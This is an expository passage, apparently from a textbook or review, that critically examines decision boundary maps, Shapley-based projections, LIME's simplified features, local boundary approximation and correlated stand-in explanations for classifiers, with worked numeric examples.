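One remedy is to use the classes when choosing the projection. In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose such a method for showing decision boundaries, mainly in chemistry.

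### Decision boundary maps

A scatter plot shows the classifier's answers only for the inputs in the plot. A decision boundary map also fills the space between them. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Project the data onto a plane, for example with t-SNE.
2. Train a second function, the inverse projection, to turn each point of the plane back into a full input. Training minimises the difference between the original inputs and their reconstructions.
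3. For every pixel of the map, reconstruct an input, run the classifier on it and colour the pixel by the answer.

We can do the same for the drilled holes by projecting them onto a line, keeping only $x_1$. The reconstruction with the smallest average squared error fills in the average vertical error, which is zero, so the point 2 on the line becomes the hole at (2, 0). The classifier accepts that hole, and the finished map shows "accept" from −3 to 3 and "reject" elsewhere.

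Every colour is correct for the reconstructed hole. But the hole at (2, 3.5) also projects to 2, and the classifier rejects it. Over the larger square, the colour matches the classifier's decision for only 54.5% of holes, while rejecting every hole would match 70.5%. The map shows the answer along one line through the middle of the square, not the most likely answer at each position.

Maps of real data with more dimensions have the same limitation. Wang and Telea measured how many directions are needed to capture 95% of the variation among neighbouring inputs. For handwritten digits, the original images needed about 53. The images reconstructed after projection by three mapping methods needed between 2 and 6, and the inputs corresponding to neighbouring pixels of the maps needed about 2. The maps therefore show a curved surface through the data space, and their boundaries are where this surface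 crosses the classifier's real boundaries.

A surface can miss important parts of a classifier. Wang and Telea trained a decision tree on three measurements of iris flowers, few enough to draw the whole classifier. Only one of the three methods showed that one class occupied two separate regions.

The shape of the surface also affects how the boundary looks. Wang and Telea, in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, compared six mapping methods on the same flowers. Two produced crumpled surfaces, which made smooth decision boundaries look jagged. In general, the surfaces closest to the data were the least smooth. A reader therefore can't tell from the map alone whether a jagged boundary comes from the classifier or the inverse projection.

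### Adding measurements to the map

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, add further views to the map so that readers can find the places where it misleads. Most of these rely on derivatives, so both the classifier and the inverse projection have to be differentiable. Four of the views measure the following:

| View | What it measures at each pixel |
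|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | The approximate smallest change to the reconstructed input that would change its class |
| Distance to the training data | How far the reconstructed input is from the nearest training example |
| Expansion | How fast the reconstructed input changes as we move across the map |
| Sensitivity | How fast the score for a chosen class changes with the reconstructed input |

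In a map of a digit classifier, the network was highly confident almost everywhere except right next to the boundaries. The distance view showed that some regions were entirely close to a boundary, including pixels that looked far from one on the map. The expansion view showed places where neighbouring pixels represented very different images, so the exact position of a boundary there meant little.

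Machado and colleagues then tested the sensitivity view by adding mislabelled images to a training set of 5,000 and retraining the classifier. Adding 10 images from a sensitive region visibly changed the classifier's map, while adding 100 from an insensitive region hardly changed it. This is good evidence for the view, though it comes from only a few examples.

In a larger test with small photographs, they generated images near the decision boundaries, labelled them all as one class, and added them to 5,000 training images. Adding 100 of these images lowered test accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and 250 lowered it by 2.2. They report no comparison with mislabelled images from elsewhere on the map, so we don't know how much of the drop came from the images' location. The results also look noisy, since accuracy for the class whose label they misused fell by 3.7 points with 100 images but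 rose by 3.7 points with 250.

These views help readers locate the distortions but don't remove them. Machado and colleagues note that a poor projection still gives a poor map, and that no controlled study has yet tested whether the views help engineers.

### Arranging images by their explanations

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) computes the Shapley values of every image's pixels and projects the images using these values instead of the pixels. Two photographs of the digit 2 in different colours may look very different but have similar Shapley values if the classifier treats them alike. The inverse projection still produces ordinary images, which the classifier can process.

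The last two columns of the table give the share of images that land on a pixel showing the classifier's own answer for them.

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Map from pixels | Map from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The new map is much better than the ordinary one for house numbers. The ordinary map breaks into small fragments, which a reader would probably blame on the classifier, even though the classifier is right 95.3% of the time. For the other two sets of images, the new map is slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

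Watkin and colleagues also value the new maps for their larger, tidier regions, but the regions are tidier partly because the maps are made from Shapley values. An image's Shapley values add up to the difference between its score and a reference score, so the layout already contains information about the classifier's answer. Tidy regions on the map are therefore weak evidence that the classifier's real regions are simple.

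With either kind of map, the reconstructed images of aeroplanes and animals were coloured blurs that didn't resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues consider this harmless, or even useful, because it shows how the classifier behaves further from the data. That is useful for studying such behaviour, but we learn little from it about how the classifier handles real photographs of deer.

In the house-number map, the digits 3 and 7 each had separate regions for bright digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on bright ones. This led Watkin and colleagues to filter only the images in these two classes, keeping just the edges. They report a 1.3% gain in accuracy, compared with 0.65% in earlier work that filtered every class. It's unclear how this would work on new images, since their class isn't known in advance. If the researchers also filtered the 3s and 7s in the test set, the filter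 could have revealed the class.

Another approach is to let the user move the surface. In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) train a network to store the information lost in the projection as 16 extra numbers per image. The user can change these numbers for part of the map with a slider, which pulls the surface towards a chosen image. Each setting shows only one surface, but the user can explore many. The paper demonstrates the method by making a frowning dog smile, not by explaining a classifier.

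### LIME's simplified features

A map is meant to show a large part of the classifier at once, while LIME, a popular method from 2016, explains a single prediction with a short weighted sum. It first describes the input as a list of on/off switches. For a photograph, each switch shows or hides one segment, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. For a table, a switch can record whether a value falls in the same range as the one being explained, for example whether age is between 30 and 40.

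LIME then creates many variants of the input and runs the classifier on each. It gives a variant $z$ at distance $\lVert z - z_0\rVert$ from the original $z_0$ a weight such as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

so that close variants count most. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the switches to the classifier's probabilities. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

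For tables, the switches are a many-to-one map, because all values in a range become the same. The classifier still receives exact values, unlike in the study by Hwang and colleagues, who rounded ages before passing them to the classifier. Only the weighted sum uses ranges, so it can't show any change within a range, and the choice of ranges can even reverse its weights.

The ellipse shows how this happens. We draw holes evenly from the larger square, count "accept" as 1 and "reject" as 0, and leave out distance weighting to keep the arithmetic simple. The weight of a switch is then the acceptance rate inside the range minus the rate outside it. The table gives the weight for the horizontal error.

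| Hole | Four equal ranges, with edges at −2, 0 and 2 | Three equal ranges, with edges at −1.33 and 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 1) | +0.22 | −0.14 |
| (2.1, 1) | −0.22 | −0.14 |

The classifier accepts both holes, which are 0.2 mm apart. With four ranges, the horizontal error counts in favour of accepting one hole and against the other. With three ranges, it counts against both. Each weight is a correct average over its range, but an engineer who saw only one would think it described the individual hole.

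Segments cause a similar problem in images. Suppose the score is $3a - 3b + c$, where each letter is 1 if a particular patch of the image is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If each patch is a separate feature, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. If the segmentation joins the first two patches, their combined weight is 0, and only the third patch seems to matter.

Hiding segments also can't reveal the importance of something that isn't in the image. A 7 may count as a 7 partly because it lacks the line along the bottom that would make it look like a 2. *Decision Boundary Approximation* (Vlassopoulos, 2019), a thesis, presents an alternative to LIME that compares the image with examples from the other class, so its explanations of handwritten digits could include such absent features.

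### Approximating the boundary in a learned space

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues develop this alternative for photographs in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020). They argue that people affected by a decision care about what would change it. A rejected mortgage applicant gains nothing from learning how to lower an estimated risk from 0.62 to 0.61 if the bank would still say no.

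The method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other turns the list back into an image. Distances between these lists are meant to reflect meaningful differences between images better than pixel distances do. The user also labels some images with attributes, such as "smiling", and a simple classifier learns to predict each attribute from the list.

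To explain a prediction, the method compresses the image and draws lines from it to nearby training images of the other class. It finds a point on each line where the classifier's prediction changes, and keeps the closest one. It then generates points around it, runs the classifier on the images reconstructed from them, and fits a linear boundary in terms of the user's attributes.

For one test, Vlassopoulos and colleagues drew artificial flowers with known petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. Each image consists of 49,152 numbers, which the autoencoder compresses to 10, and the explanation uses 5 attributes. The class depended on two known weighted sums of the flower's measurements, and a network learned to predict the class with 98.75% accuracy.

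They compared the explanations with the weights of the nearer of the two true boundaries, using a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored 0.858 on average over 50 images, and a version of LIME that they adapted to the same compressed space scored 0.570. This is a strong result because the correct answer was known, but it doesn't measure how well ordinary LIME works with image segments.

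The fidelity figures for the new method (97.0%) and the adapted LIME (21.7%) can't be compared directly. The 97.0% is the share of generated points that the linear boundary puts in the same class as the network does. The 21.7% is the share of the variation in the network's probabilities that LIME's weighted sum accounts for. If a network's probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 at the boundary, a weighted sum can classify every point correctly and still fit the probabilities poorly. The two methods also used different points.

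On celebrity photographs, where the network had to recognise smiling women, the two methods found similarly short routes to the boundary (2.0 and 2.1 in the compressed space). Both also showed that the network responded to open mouths and blur, which shouldn't matter. The effect of blur would be very hard to see in a map of important pixels.

The two methods can disagree sharply about a single case. For one patient in a heart disease data set, the number of major blood vessels visible in a scan counted strongly towards heart disease according to the new method, and strongly against it according to LIME. Both explanations could be right, because the new method describes the nearest part of the boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient.

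Compressing and reconstructing the image changed the network's answer for about 10% of the flowers and 9% of the celebrities. Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested their explanations only on images whose answer stayed the same, so the results don't apply to the rest. A user can easily check whether compression changes the answer for any image before trusting its explanation.

An attribute can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Vlassopoulos and colleagues give the example of a user who labels photographs in which all the men have short hair and all the women have long hair. The attribute "male" then partly measures hair length. If the network relies on hair length, the explanation may attribute its decision to gender.

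### Explaining with correlated stand-ins

Nõmm deliberately makes such a substitution in his last example, whose applicability he admits is open to question. Each of the classifier's three features has a closely correlated partner, and the explanation uses only the partners.

Suppose a classifier decides whether a machine needs servicing from the temperatures of its three bearings. It subtracts each temperature's average, divides by its typical spread, and calls for a service if the three results add up to more than zero. Engineers prefer to think about vibration, which normally rises with temperature, so the explanation applies the same rule to the three vibration levels, scaled the same way.

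If all the measurements follow a joint normal distribution and the two sums have a correlation of $r$, the two rules agree with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

When the pairs are independent of each other, $r$ is the average of their three correlations.

| Correlation within each pair | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 89.9% |
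| 0.99, 0.99, 0 | 72.9% |
| 0.99, 0.99, −0.99 | 60.7% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 50.0% |

Even with a correlation of 0.99, the explanation is wrong about one decision in 22. If someone installs a fan whose cooling breaks the correlation for one bearing, the explanation is wrong about more than one decision in four, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The explanation can also lead to useless repairs. Suppose a machine's temperatures are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, and its vibration levels have the same values. Both sums are 0.9, so both rules flag the machine for service. An engineer who trusts the explanation installs rubber mounts that lower the first vibration level to −1. The vibration sum falls to −0.9, but if the bearings stay just as hot, the classifier still flags the machine.

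Testing the explanation on more data from the same machines wouldn't reveal the problem, because agreement would stay at 95.5%. A better test is to change the vibration levels while keeping the temperatures fixed. The classifier's answer will stay the same, which shows that vibration has no effect on it. If we can't do this with real machines, we can combine the temperatures of one machine with the vibration levels of another, chosen at random. Agreement then falls to 50%, the level expected by chance.

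Nõmm's definition of an interpretation requires a map from the classifier's features to the new ones. Pyreal's "San Bruno" meets this requirement because the neighbourhood follows from latitude and longitude. Measured vibration doesn't, because two machines with the same temperatures can vibrate differently. We could calculate the expected vibration from each temperature, and an explanation using it would match the classifier exactly. But expected vibration is only temperature in different units, and would often differ from what an engineer measured with a vibration meter.

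A stand-in can be useful for predicting what the classifier will do, as long as someone keeps checking that the correlation holds, but it can't serve as the reason for a decision. If a lender's model scored income and the rejection letter mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood because the two are correlated, the letter would cite a factor the model never used.
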